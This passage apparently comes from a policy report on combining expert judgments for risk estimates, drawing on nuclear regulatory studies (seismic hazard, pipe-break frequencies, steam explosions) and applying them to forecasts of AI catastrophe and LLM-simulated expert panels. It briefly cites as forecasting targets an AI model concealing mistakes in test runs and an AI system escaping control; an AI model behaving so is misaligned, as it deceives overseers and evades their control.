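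Clemen also asked whether the scoring encourages honesty on each question. Cooke had shown that, over a large number of questions, experts do best by stating their true beliefs on average. But with ten questions, an expert who was sure of every answer would score 0.55 by being honest and could score 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and one too low.

The NRC staff have not taken a side on how to weight experts' judgments. They say that the members of an unbiased panel should ideally get equal weights, and that other weights may be worth considering if the panel is unbalanced or some members ignore part of the evidence. They warn that weighting experts unequally without a clear method for testing them could add bias.

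### Why the EU and the NRC kept equal weights

In 1991 the NRC and the European Commission began a joint project on the computer codes that estimate the harm from a release of radioactive material. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes the procedure, which the organisers adapted from NUREG-1150. Selection committees chose 68 experts for panels on subjects such as the spread of the radioactive cloud, the food chain and the effects on health. The experts had 6 to 10 weeks to prepare their answers and explained their methods to one another without revealing their numbers.

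The organisers asked only about quantities that somebody could in principle measure, and most panels also answered seed questions. Goossens and Cooke calculated what each weighting method would have scored:

| Panel | Seed questions | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the cloud through the air | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling on the ground in dry weather | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
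| Settling on the ground in rain | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transfer through farm animals | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Transfer through soil and plants | 31 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early effects on health | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The performance weights have the usual advantage here, since they are scored on the same seed questions used to set them. The poor scores for equal weighting are harder to dismiss, because its weights didn't depend on those questions. In the dry-weather panel, 13 of the 14 measured values fell above the combined median. Most of the experts had evidently made a similar mistake, and averaging their estimates cannot cancel that out.

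The project still used equal weights for its results. Goossens and colleagues say only that the organisers chose this for "programmatic reasons". Cooke and Goossens later explained that the aim was a political consensus. In a study of that kind, the organisers include the same number of experts from each interested group and weight them equally, so that no group can complain of being left out. The two governments had reason to prefer this because they wanted to use the same results.

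The drawback was that the combined ranges were wide. For one measure of how settled material gets back into the air, the top of the range was more than 10,000 times the bottom.

The organisers didn't weight the experts by their scores, but the scores still showed which averages to distrust. Neither equal nor performance weighting worked for the soil and plant panel, and re-examining its data didn't explain why. Cooke and Goossens attribute this to bad luck and the small number of experts. They have no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the average is acceptably calibrated, so an agency that finds performance weights politically awkward can publish the plain average with its score.

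### Seed questions for AI

Some seed questions about AI are easy to write. An agency could ask how many tasks in a new hacking test the next major model will complete, in what share of test runs a particular model will conceal a mistake, or how many serious incidents developers will report in the coming year. The agency would have the answers within weeks or months, and could also see whether an expert is keeping up with a fast-moving field.

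It is much less clear that skill at these questions carries over to estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An expert who predicts test results well probably has useful judgment about which abilities AI systems will gain, but that skill is little evidence that the expert can judge whether a government would react in time to a system that had escaped control. Past emergencies might supply seed questions about how governments react, but the experts would already know how the famous ones ended.

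In the tournament described earlier, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the questions that have resolved. Using those questions as seed questions would probably have given the two groups similar weights and left the eightfold gap in their extinction estimates almost unchanged.

Cooke's score can also miss large errors about small probabilities, because it checks only whether the right share of true answers falls below an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values. An expert could pass that test and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000.

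Cooke and Goossens say their method applies only where relevant theories and measurements exist, and where people judge performance on the seed questions to be relevant to the real ones. If analysts can't find such questions, they should settle for a survey of opinion or a balanced panel with equal weights. By that standard, an agency could justify performance weights for some early steps towards an AI catastrophe, such as a system gaining a dangerous ability, but not currently for a single probability of extinction.

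### Language models as the panel

Human experts have time for perhaps a few dozen seed questions, while a language model can answer thousands. Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) tested whether models could stand in for a Delphi panel, whose members revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary of the others' views. They had a single model play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, as well as the mediator who wrote the summary.

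One of their tests worked much like a set of seed questions. The researchers took published results for AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, including Cybench and BountyBench, hid one result at a time, and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the others. The panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the task sets, the estimates became close to useless, so the models had relied on what they knew about particular AI systems.

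The simulated experts also gave a plausible range for each answer. These ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. A regulator who did so would probably underestimate the uncertainty, as human experts often do.

The researchers then repeated three human studies. In one, two human panels' estimates of how much AI would help attackers develop malware had differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5.0 points of one panel's. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, both models' estimates tracked the human medians well for probabilities but diverged from them on the number of attackers and attempts.

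Both models also gave oddly low figures for the average ransom. The worksheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was only about victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two numbers, which gives $165,000. Once the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. The researchers were able to find the ambiguity from the models' written reasoning and repeat the exercise, which would have been slow and expensive with people.

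The third study concerned sea level rise from melting ice. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Assigning roles to simulated experts produced little diversity. Experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after reading the summary. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. An agency using such panels should therefore run several models and treat the differences between them and the first-round spread as better signs of uncertainty than the final agreement.

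This supports using models for narrow questions with good evidence, such as the success rate of a hacking tool. The models and the human experts diverged most on distant dates and open-ended quantities, and estimates of AI catastrophe usually involve both. A model may also repeat published estimates of extinction risk from its training data, and the company that built it has an interest in its answer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better. An agency can test each new model with seed questions whose answers appeared only after its training ended.

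## Combining experts who disagree

Training and scoring can improve each expert's answer, but an agency may still get answers that differ a hundredfold, and it usually needs one number for its risk model. The NUREG-1150 analysts took a plain average. Other kinds of average give very different results when experts are far apart.

Suppose three experts estimate the frequency of a pipe break at 1, 10 and 1,000 per million years. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is 337. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 22. The median, the middle answer, is 10. If the third expert had said 100 instead of 1,000, the arithmetic mean would be 37 and the geometric mean 10, but the median would still be 10.

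### Two studies of the same earthquakes

A seismic hazard estimate gives the yearly frequency with which the ground at a site shakes harder than a stated level. To calculate it, analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how often they happen, how large they are and how the shaking weakens with distance, which is described by a ground-motion model. The eastern United States has few instrument records of strong earthquakes, so experts have to estimate much of this.

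Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, developed earthquake hazard estimates for eastern sites between 1981 and 1989. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute published a rival study in 1989. Livermore questioned its experts individually, while the Institute worked through teams of earth scientists. According to the Commission, the mean hazards differed significantly between the two studies, as did individual experts' assessments within each study. The medians were much closer. NUREG-1150 presented the earthquake risk at Surry and Peach Bottom calculated with each set of figures, without choosing between the studies.

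Much of the gap came from one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whose preferred model predicted far stronger shaking than the others' did. An extreme case shows how one person can do this. Suppose four experts give a model zero weight, and the fifth, who developed it, gives it full weight. Under equal weighting, the model enters the combined answer at 20%. If it predicts 100 times the hazard that the other four expect, the mean becomes:

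(4 × 1 + 100) / 5 = 20.8

The mean has risen almost 21-fold. The geometric mean has risen 2.5-fold, and the median of the five answers is still 1.

If the fifth expert really has a one in five chance of being right, the mean of 20.8 is correct, and an agency that uses the median ignores a 20% chance of a hundredfold hazard. But the 20% is poorly supported, because it only reflects this expert holding one of the five seats. If the expert were weighted by a following of one specialist in 50, the mean would be only about three times the other experts' estimate.

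### The seismic committee's remedy

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that the studies had reached different results mainly because of their procedures, and less because of technical disagreements.

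The phrase "center, body, and range", which the NRC now applies to expert panels of every kind, comes from this work. Under the committee's approach, an agency should try to represent what the whole informed technical community believes, including how many specialists hold each view. Averaging the estimates of whichever five people joined the panel may represent that community poorly.

The committee gave this job to an integrator. In the most elaborate studies, the integrator also runs workshops, where the experts first defend their own models as proponents, then act as evaluators and judge every model impartially, including their own. The integrator then draws up a distribution for the whole community and takes responsibility for it. An expert with an outlying model can still argue for it, but if nobody else finds it credible, the integrator doesn't have to give it a fifth of the weight.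 The committee defined four levels of study, each more expensive and complex than the last, so that an agency wouldn't need full workshops for a minor question.

### What the critics said

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and is unrelated to the NRC, set up a panel to review the committee's report. The panel liked the integrator's role and the way it had worked in two trial workshops on ground motion. By the end of the second workshop, the participants agreed so broadly that the panel thought it might be possible to agree on one standard ground-motion model for the eastern states. That result supports the committee's claim that better procedure could remove much of the disagreement.

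The reviewers were less convinced by other parts. They doubted that any expert could judge what all informed specialists think about every relevant question. An earthquake specialist may know what a few dozen colleagues think about ground motion but have little idea what they think about a particular fault.

The reviewers also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and the explanation of how to combine opinions hard to follow. They suggested that an integrator's judgment might be at least as valid as a formula. They had asked the committee to document how it had drawn its lessons from earlier studies, but the final report cited only the Livermore and Electric Power Research Institute studies, and two cases are thin support for a general conclusion about procedure.

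Another drawback of the remedy is that it shifts influence from the outlying expert to the integrator. An integrator who thinks a dissenter is a crank can reduce the weight of that view to almost nothing, and dissenters are sometimes right. As a safeguard, the integrator has to explain the weights in writing, which nobody has to do when five experts' answers are simply averaged.

### How often does a large pipe break?

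Reactors must have emergency cooling that can cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. The NRC's staff consider such a break extremely unlikely, and in the early 2000s they began work on an alternative rule that would apply the strictest requirements only up to a smaller break size. To choose that size, the staff needed to know how often pipes of each width break, but no reactor had ever had a large break.

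Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff turned to expert elicitation and published the result in April 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829). The 12 panelists came from reactor companies, consultancies, American national laboratories, the Swedish nuclear regulator and a German reactor safety organisation. The report lists their names but identifies their answers only by letter.

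A few panel members first calculated break frequencies for some well-defined base cases, using operating records and models of how cracks grow. Each member then compared other pipes with a base case, for example by judging that a certain weld was three times as likely to fail, and gave a middle value with upper and lower bounds. This meant nobody had to estimate a tiny probability directly, which people find difficult. But everyone's answers depended on a few colleagues' calculations, so the panel was less independent than 12 separate opinions would be.

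The panel members mostly agreed about the causes of breaks, such as corrosion cracking near welds, but their estimates differed widely. For the largest breaks, the 95% confidence limits around the panel's combined estimate differed by as much as a factor of 1,000.

### Correcting for overconfidence

The organisers expected the ranges to be too narrow, as experts' ranges usually are. In one correction, they treated every 90% range as a 50% range. If an expert's upper bound was 10 times the middle value, the correction raised it to about 275 times.

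The results were not believable. For breaks at least three inches wide in pressurised water reactors, the mean frequencies for six of the nine members who had answered were now above 1 in 1,000 per year, and three of those were above 1 in 100. These figures were far higher than the operating record or the base cases suggested, and none of these members had given a reason for expecting so many breaks.

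The organisers settled on a milder correction that changed only the most confident members' answers. They calculated the typical ratio of the panel's upper bounds to its middle values, which was 13 for seven-inch breaks in pressurised water reactors. They then raised any lower ratio to 13, so a member's ratio of 5 became 13, while a ratio of 30 stayed the same. Raising the ratio from 5 to 13 leaves the middle value unchanged but increases the mean from about 1.6 times the middle value to about 3.3 times, because a longer upper tail pulls the mean up. Across the whole panel, the correction roughly doubled the means at most.

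Alan Brothers of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whom the NRC asked for an outside review, doubted that the panel's estimates needed any correction for overconfidence. In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (2005), he pointed out that the members had been overconfident on general-knowledge questions, which is weak evidence of how they judge pipes. He also cited research suggesting that specialists who are used to estimating probabilities may not be overconfident, and that asking for ratios may help. Neither side could test its view on large breaks, but the dispute hardly mattered, because the milder correction changed the result only slightly, much less than the choice of average did.

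### One panel, two averages

The organisers' main estimates are geometric means, but they also calculated arithmetic means from the same answers. Both are mean frequencies per million years of operation for one reactor, after the correction for overconfidence. Boiling water reactors, such as those at Peach Bottom, are one of the two common American types.

| Reactor type | Break at least this wide | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Ratio |
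|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | ½ inch | 650 | 1,400 | 2 |
| Boiling water | 3¼ inches | 29 | 340 | 12 |
| Boiling water | 7 inches | 7.3 | 260 | 36 |
| Boiling water | 18 inches | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Pressurised water | ½ inch | 7,300 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Pressurised water | 3 inches | 16 | 73 | 5 |
| Pressurised water | 7 inches | 1.6 | 9.4 | 6 |
| Pressurised water | 14 inches | 0.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
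| Pressurised water | 31 inches | 0.029 | 1.5 | 52 |

For a seven-inch break in a boiling water reactor, the geometric mean of the panel's estimates is about one break in 140,000 years, and the arithmetic mean is about one in 3,800. Most of that difference comes from Panelist C, whose frequency was about 100 times as high as the other members'. C was worried about corrosion cracking in the large pipes that recirculate the cooling water, and expected a failure there to become a large break immediately.

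For the widest breaks in pressurised water reactors, C raised the arithmetic mean in another way. C's middle values were in line with the panel's, but C was much less certain than the others, and the long upper tail of C's distribution gave it a high mean. An expert can therefore dominate an arithmetic mean just by being less certain. Panelist A also raised the average, with middle values well above everyone else's.

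The organisers also tried averaging the members' whole distributions, as the NUREG-1150 analysts had done. For the seven-inch break in a boiling water reactor, the resulting distribution had a mean more than 180 times its median. Either figure alone would badly mislead a reader who took it for the panel's typical view.

In operating records through 2006, the smallest breaks happened at a rate of about 550 per million years in boiling water reactors and 3,600 in pressurised water reactors. The geometric means are closer to both figures than the arithmetic means are. But the members had seen the operating record before they answered, and they disagreed least about small breaks, so this is weak evidence about which average is better for a 14-inch break.

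The geometric mean also has a serious fault for a safety regulator, because very low answers can drag it down. Two members judged the widest break in boiling water reactors about a hundredth as likely as the others did, and the geometric mean was a fifth of the median. An answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. If the Peach Bottom panel had used a geometric mean, members who thought the steel shell would almost never fail could have outweighed a larger number of colleagues who were sure it would.

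### Reviewers and advisers

Brothers thought the geometric mean was a reasonable compromise. He argued that one person's opinion should not decide the group's answer, especially when members may not have equal expertise on every question. Some analysts would go further and throw out the highest and lowest answers, as some Olympic sports do with judges' scores. Brothers also warned that an overcautious estimate can make an agency spend money that would do more good elsewhere. He did not think any rule suits every case.

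He illustrated this with an example from Robert Winkler and Robert Clemen, the critic of Cooke's method. Suppose you think rain is 50% likely, and ten forecasters each tell you 55%. Every kind of average gives 55%. But if each forecaster has separate evidence, the evidence for rain adds up, and the combined probability is about 88%. Averaging makes sense only when experts share most of their evidence. The pipe panel's members did, since they had all seen the same operating record and base cases.

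The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed the study about a dozen times between 2001 and 2005. George Apostolakis, who had served on the Kouts committee and the seismic committee, chaired a session in November 2004. He observed there that the official pipe-break frequencies seemed to change every few years, and that each new study criticised the one before (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee*, 2004). He added that one of the panel's members had worked on an earlier industry study whose authors now urged people not to use its figures.

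He concluded that the true uncertainty was larger than the panel's ranges by an amount nobody could quantify, so the agency would need to add a safety margin. Lee Abramson, who had helped run the elicitation, replied that the experts should give their best estimates and leave any margin to the regulator. These positions are compatible, and Abramson's has the advantage of showing readers how much of a cautious figure comes from the evidence and how much from policy. Another member, Graham Wallis, called expert elicitation "a necessary evil" and said that it couldn't make data out of nothing.

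The argument about averages was still going three years later. In the session recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007), Rob Tregoning of the NRC staff called the method of combining the answers one of the study's most controversial features. He defended the geometric mean as consistent with the study's aim of finding the middle of the group's opinion. Apostolakis called this "really a tautology". He had a point, because the geometric mean does land near the middle of the answers, but that cannot show that a regulator should want the middle.

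### Choosing a break size

The final report does not recommend one set of frequencies for every use. According to its foreword, users should first consider what they need the frequencies for, and the staff looked at the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for the proposed rule. They chose 14 inches for pressurised water reactors.

If the cut-off were 1 break in 100,000 years, or 10 per million years, breaks in pressurised water reactors would become rarer than that somewhere between three and seven inches by the geometric mean, and at just under seven inches by the arithmetic mean. A limit of 14 inches is well above both sizes, so the staff did not have to settle which average was right. For boiling water reactors, the geometric mean falls below the same cut-off before seven inches, but the arithmetic mean does so only somewhere between seven and 18 inches, so a limit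 of seven inches would have depended on ignoring Panelist C.

Despite the margin, the advisory committee recommended in November 2006 against issuing the rule as drafted and asked for numerous significant changes. In August 2007, the NRC's commissioners reduced the rule's priority from high to medium. They agreed with the committee that it should keep more defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that safety doesn't rest on one estimate. In November 2007, the staff were still working out a schedule for finishing the rule.

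### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The pipe panel had one or two outliers, whereas AI forecasters tend to fall into camps. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought two camps together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Lohn reports that the sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. Elsewhere he describes the outcome as extinction by 2100, but "existential catastrophe" can also cover a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

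The arithmetic mean of the two figures is 12.6%, and the geometric mean is 1.6%. Neither is close to what either group believes. The median, which was so stable in the earthquake example, is worse still when there are two camps. Suppose an agency convenes 11 people who each give their own group's figure:

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sceptics, 5 concerned | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
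| 5 sceptics, 6 concerned | 13.7% | 2.0% | 25% |

Replacing one person multiplies the median by 250 but barely changes the arithmetic mean. Among the earthquake experts, though, the arithmetic mean was the most sensitive of the three averages to a single expert.

The two means also reflect different views of the disagreement. The arithmetic mean suits an agency that thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. A 50% chance that the figure is 25% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1% give an overall probability of 12.6%. The geometric mean suits an agency that thinks both camps are reading the same evidence with some error. Lohn describes a refined version, logarithmic pooling, which averages the experts' probabilities on a logarithmic scale and then adjusts the result so that the chances for and against add up to one. For these two groups it gives 1.8%.

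The two pooling methods respond differently to new evidence. If a discovery multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten, the sceptics should move from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group from 25% to 77%. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% whether the agency pools the old figures and then updates the result, or lets each group update first. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 59% and updating first gives 39%. The 39% is too low because the groups still have equal weights, although the concerned group had expected such a discovery more than the sceptics had and so deserves more weight after it. Since evidence about AI arrives every month, an agency that uses an arithmetic mean would have to keep revising how much it trusts each group.

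### What the two groups disagreed about

Lohn's summary of the collaboration suggests that the groups differed in how they reasoned. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

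The distrust has some basis. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely to hold, the whole argument holds only 33% of the time. But that discount would lower an estimate from near certainty to 33%, not to 0.1%. To get to 0.1%, the sceptics must also have positive reasons to think that catastrophe won't happen, such as people having time to notice trouble and respond. Lohn's questions about Belief and Plausibility could help separate such reasons from ignorance.

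This makes a repeat of the ground-motion workshops less promising. Earthquake specialists could compare their models with each other and with the same recordings and find that they mostly agreed, but there are no comparable data for deciding how far to trust a chain of reasoning about an event that has never happened. A workshop might still find narrower questions on which the camps expect different things in the next year or two, and the answers could eventually shift the weights.

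### When to publish two figures

A single figure is reasonable when the experts' answers scatter around a central value and different ways of averaging them lead to the same decision, as they did for the 14-inch pipe. It is a poor choice when the experts split into separate camps, particularly if the size of each camp depended on whom the organisers invited. Performance weighting could justify favouring one camp, but only if good seed questions exist. Without them, an agency should publish each camp's range and reasons, explain how it chose the experts, and give no combined number.

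The agency can still act despite this disagreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and that a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth $5 billion at the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% and $1.25 trillion at the concerned group's estimate of 25%. If it costs $1 billion, both groups should support it, and the agency doesn't need to average their estimates.

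If the safeguard costs $100 billion, the two camps disagree on whether it is worth buying, and the two averages also give opposite answers. The arithmetic mean makes the safeguard worth about $630 billion, and the geometric mean makes it worth about $80 billion. An official who published only one average would have made the decision by choosing a formula. With both camps' figures, the official can work out that the safeguard pays for itself if the concerned group has more than about an 8% chance of being right, and then has to defend a view on whether it does.

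## Checking elicited numbers against later evidence

A regulator can average the experts' answers, or publish two sets of them, and still not know whether any were right. A single accident couldn't show that an estimated 10% chance of containment failure was wrong, because 10% events sometimes happen. But later evidence, which varies a lot in strength, can help check the estimates. Researchers ran experiments whose results the experts hadn't had, the NRC asked a second group of specialists about one of the same events, and the world's reactors built up a record of accidents and near misses.

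### Molten debris in the containment

When a reactor vessel fails at high pressure, molten debris sprays out and heats the air in the containment, which is one cause of the resulting pressure surge. Engineers call this direct containment heating. *Completion of Research to Address Direct Containment Heating Issue* (Thadani, 2000) traces the concern to a 1981 study of the Zion plant.

Direct heating accounted for about 80% of the expected early deaths at Surry in the first draft of NUREG-1150 and about 17% in the final version, according to the NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the study. If expected deaths from every other cause had stayed the same, that would be roughly a 20-fold drop in those from direct heating. The estimates for Zion also fell, but direct heating became significant at Sequoyah, where it had hardly mattered in the first draft.

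The estimate for Surry dropped mainly because the analysts came to think the vessel was less likely to be at high pressure when it failed. For one type of total power loss, they had first assumed high pressure in about 66% of cases. In the final version, some or all of the pressure escaped beforehand in 97% of cases, because an overheated pipe or pump seal gave way or a valve stuck open. The analysts also now assumed that workers would restore outside power in 60% of cases, and that this would stop the accident in 90% of those. The experts' view of the debris changed little, as they lowered the top of their pressure range only slightly and still thought a dangerous surge was credible.

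The NRC appendix acknowledges that the evidence for the lower figure was weak. That figure depended on parts of the reactor breaking at a favorable moment, which computer codes predicted but no experiment had confirmed. At Three Mile Island, the core was severely damaged at high pressure, but the reactor did not come close to such a break. So the second estimate, though much lower than the first, was not much better supported.

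Better support came in the 1990s, when Sandia and Argonne national laboratories ran matching experiments at 1/40, 1/10 and 1/6 linear scale, using models that copied the layout of actual containments. Thadani describes two findings that settled the matter. Small rooms between the vessel and the main space of the containment trapped most of the debris, and the debris met only a small part of the escaping steam, so most of its heat never reached the containment air.

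Analysts put probability distributions on the amount of melt and the share of zirconium that had reacted with steam, calculated the resulting pressure, and compared it with the range of pressures at which each building might fail. At most plants with large containments, the chance of failure was below 1 in 1,000 even if the core melted at high pressure. The chance was 15% at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and 21% at Maine Yankee, the two most vulnerable plants in this group. Since pressure would probably escape before the vessel failed in about nine accidents out of ten, Thadani estimated their overall chance of failure at about 2%.

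The NRC used a numerical definition when it called the issue resolved. *Resolution of the direct containment heating issue for all Westinghouse plants*, by Pilch, Allen and Klamerus, counted it as resolved at any plant where the chance of failure was below 10%, or below 1% in a quicker screening calculation. A different threshold would have produced a different list of resolved plants.

Ten American reactors had smaller, weaker containments that use beds of ice to condense steam, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not resolve the issue for them in the same way. Thadani reports that the larger danger at these plants was hydrogen. Igniters are supposed to burn it off before much builds up, but they do not work in a total power loss. The chance of early containment failure after core damage was between 0.4% and 6% at every such plant except McGuire, in North Carolina, where it was about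 14%. NUREG-1150 had put it at 7% for Sequoyah, another of these plants. That estimate was close, but hydrogen turned out to contribute more to the risk than direct heating did. An elicited total can be roughly right even when the experts have misjudged the main cause.

In 1988 the NRC told plant owners that they need not make major modifications until the research was finished. For most of them this was the right advice. If the agency had ordered changes based on the 80% figure, owners of plants like Surry would have paid to prevent something very unlikely. But the research took about 12 years, and nobody knew at the start that the results would be reassuring.

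### Asking again about steam explosions

When molten metal falls into water, the water can boil so fast that it explodes. The Reactor Safety Study considered what would happen if much of a melted core fell into the water at the bottom of the reactor vessel. An explosion might drive a mass of water and molten core upwards, tear off the top of the vessel and throw it through the containment. The study estimated that this would happen in about 1 in 100 core melts, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

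For the event to happen, the melt must pour in a mass, mix with the water and explode, and enough of the energy must go upwards. NRC staff added that the bolts holding the vessel head must fail almost simultaneously, and that in some plants the head must then break through a barrier above it.

In 1984 the NRC convened a 13-member Steam Explosion Review Group, which reported in June 1985. The NUREG-1150 analysts had its members check and revise the distributions that the analysts had built from their findings, and added the main author of a study that the group had reviewed. Two of the 14 experts gave no probability and two worked together, which left 11 sets of estimates. The NRC reports these figures for the chance that a steam explosion breaks the containment, given a core melt at low pressure:

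- The combined median was about 4 in 100,000.
- The highest median from any one expert was about 1 in 100.
- The lowest above zero was about 1 in 100,000.
- Two experts gave zero.

The experts disagreed most about the middle of the chain. Among those who gave separate figures, estimates ranged from 1% to 30% for large-scale mixing and from 1% to 100% for the vessel head failing and breaking the containment, apart from one expert whose range started lower. The largest relevant tests had typically used less than 40 pounds of melt, while a reactor can hold up to 280,000 pounds.

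The choice between mean and median mattered here too. At Surry, steam explosions accounted for about half of the mean probability of early containment failure. The other causes contributed about 0.4%, so steam explosions must have contributed a similar amount, about 100 times the combined median. Nearly all of that came from a few experts who gave high estimates.

*A Critique of Three Methodologies for Estimating the Probability of Containment Failure* (Berman, 1987) found significant uncertainties in all three methodologies. A letter in the same journal, *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure"*, described the researchers as polarised and doubted that they would soon find an acceptable way to predict the probability.

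In the mid-1990s, about ten years after the first group, the NRC polled experts again. *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure* reports that nine of the 11 considered the issue resolved from a risk perspective, meaning that the probability was very low, that it added little or nothing to a plant's total risk, and that further research was unlikely to change it much. By then Theofanous and Yuen (1995), in *The probability of alpha-mode containment failure*, had concluded from new experiments and analysis that even a break in the vessel could be regarded as "physically unreasonable".

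The second group's verdict agrees with the median of the first group and suggests that the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 100 was much too high. The Kouts committee had doubted that a repeated elicitation would give the same numbers, but on this question the later experts didn't overturn the earlier ones. This is a weaker check than the debris experiments, because nobody has dropped a reactor's worth of melt into water, and experts who read the same new papers may change their views together. The second question was also less precise, since an expert who put the probability at 1 in 10,000 and another who put it at zero could both call the issue resolved. An agency that plans to repeat an AI survey would learn more by keeping the original wording and asking for a number each time.

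### Core melts and reactor-years

Accidents provide the third check. According to the Kouts committee's report, people believed before 1975 that a severe accident would happen at most about once in a million years of reactor operation. The Reactor Safety Study raised this estimate to roughly once in 20,000 years of operation. Four years later, after fewer than 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, the core at Three Mile Island melted.

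The committee thought that accident confirmed the study, because the study had rated accidents of the same type as the most probable for a similar reactor. The accident did support the study's ranking of accident types, but not its estimated rate. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of any core melt in 500 reactor-years is only about 2.5%. An assessment can therefore be useful for ranking dangers and still underestimate their total frequency.

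The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents badly damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they should count as one event when testing a rate. That gives about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Counting each melted core separately gives about one per 4,000. Some counts are higher because they include partial melting at early or experimental plants.

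| Assumed core damage frequency per year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 870 |
| 3.5 in 100,000 (the estimate for Surry) | 0.7 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 76% |

The belief held before 1975 is clearly wrong for the world's reactors as a whole, and 1 in 100,000 is very hard to defend. An average of 1 in 10,000 is quite consistent with the record.

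Critics such as the sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana argue that the assessments leave out whole paths to an accident. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out cooling and backup power, which assessors might have treated as separate protections. Downer has also argued that after each disaster, the industry's defenders dismiss it as an exception, saying that the plant had an unusual design, its operators broke the rules, or engineers have since fixed the problem.

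*Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized risk assessments for assuming that American plants always met safety requirements, although their owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. The results also varied between near-identical plants. Watts Bar, in Tennessee, was originally estimated to be about 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced the ratio to two. Some of the original gap must have come from the analysts' choices, so at least one of the original estimates was badly off, whatever the accident record shows.

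Defenders reply that the pooled record mixes unlike plants. Chernobyl's reactor could gain power as its cooling water boiled away, and it lacked Western-style containment. Designers of a plant on a safer coast don't need to give Fukushima's tsunami full weight. Operator training and control rooms improved after Three Mile Island, and many plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. Many published core damage frequencies also cover only faults that start inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami can't refute them.

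These points are reasonable for any single plant. Surry may have a frequency of 3.5 in 100,000 while the world average is several times higher. But a defender who removes each accident after engineers have fixed its cause will always end up with zero accidents. The next accident will probably have a cause that nobody has fixed yet, so the past rate of surprises is still relevant. Each exclusion also discards operating years, which leaves less evidence that the remaining plants are safe.

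### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an event has a yearly chance p at each reactor. The chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is about e to the power of −pN. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so with no events in N years:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / N

A regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or 300 years of operation for a fleet of 100 reactors. Supporting the Surry estimate would take about 86,000 accident-free reactor-years. If one accident occurred, the requirement for the 1 in 10,000 rate would rise to about 47,000 reactor-years.

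American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. That record gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, about 19 times the Surry estimate. Even if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, nearly six times Surry's, the chance of seeing no core melts over that period would be 41%. American experience alone therefore can't confirm or refute the assessments.

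### Accident precursors

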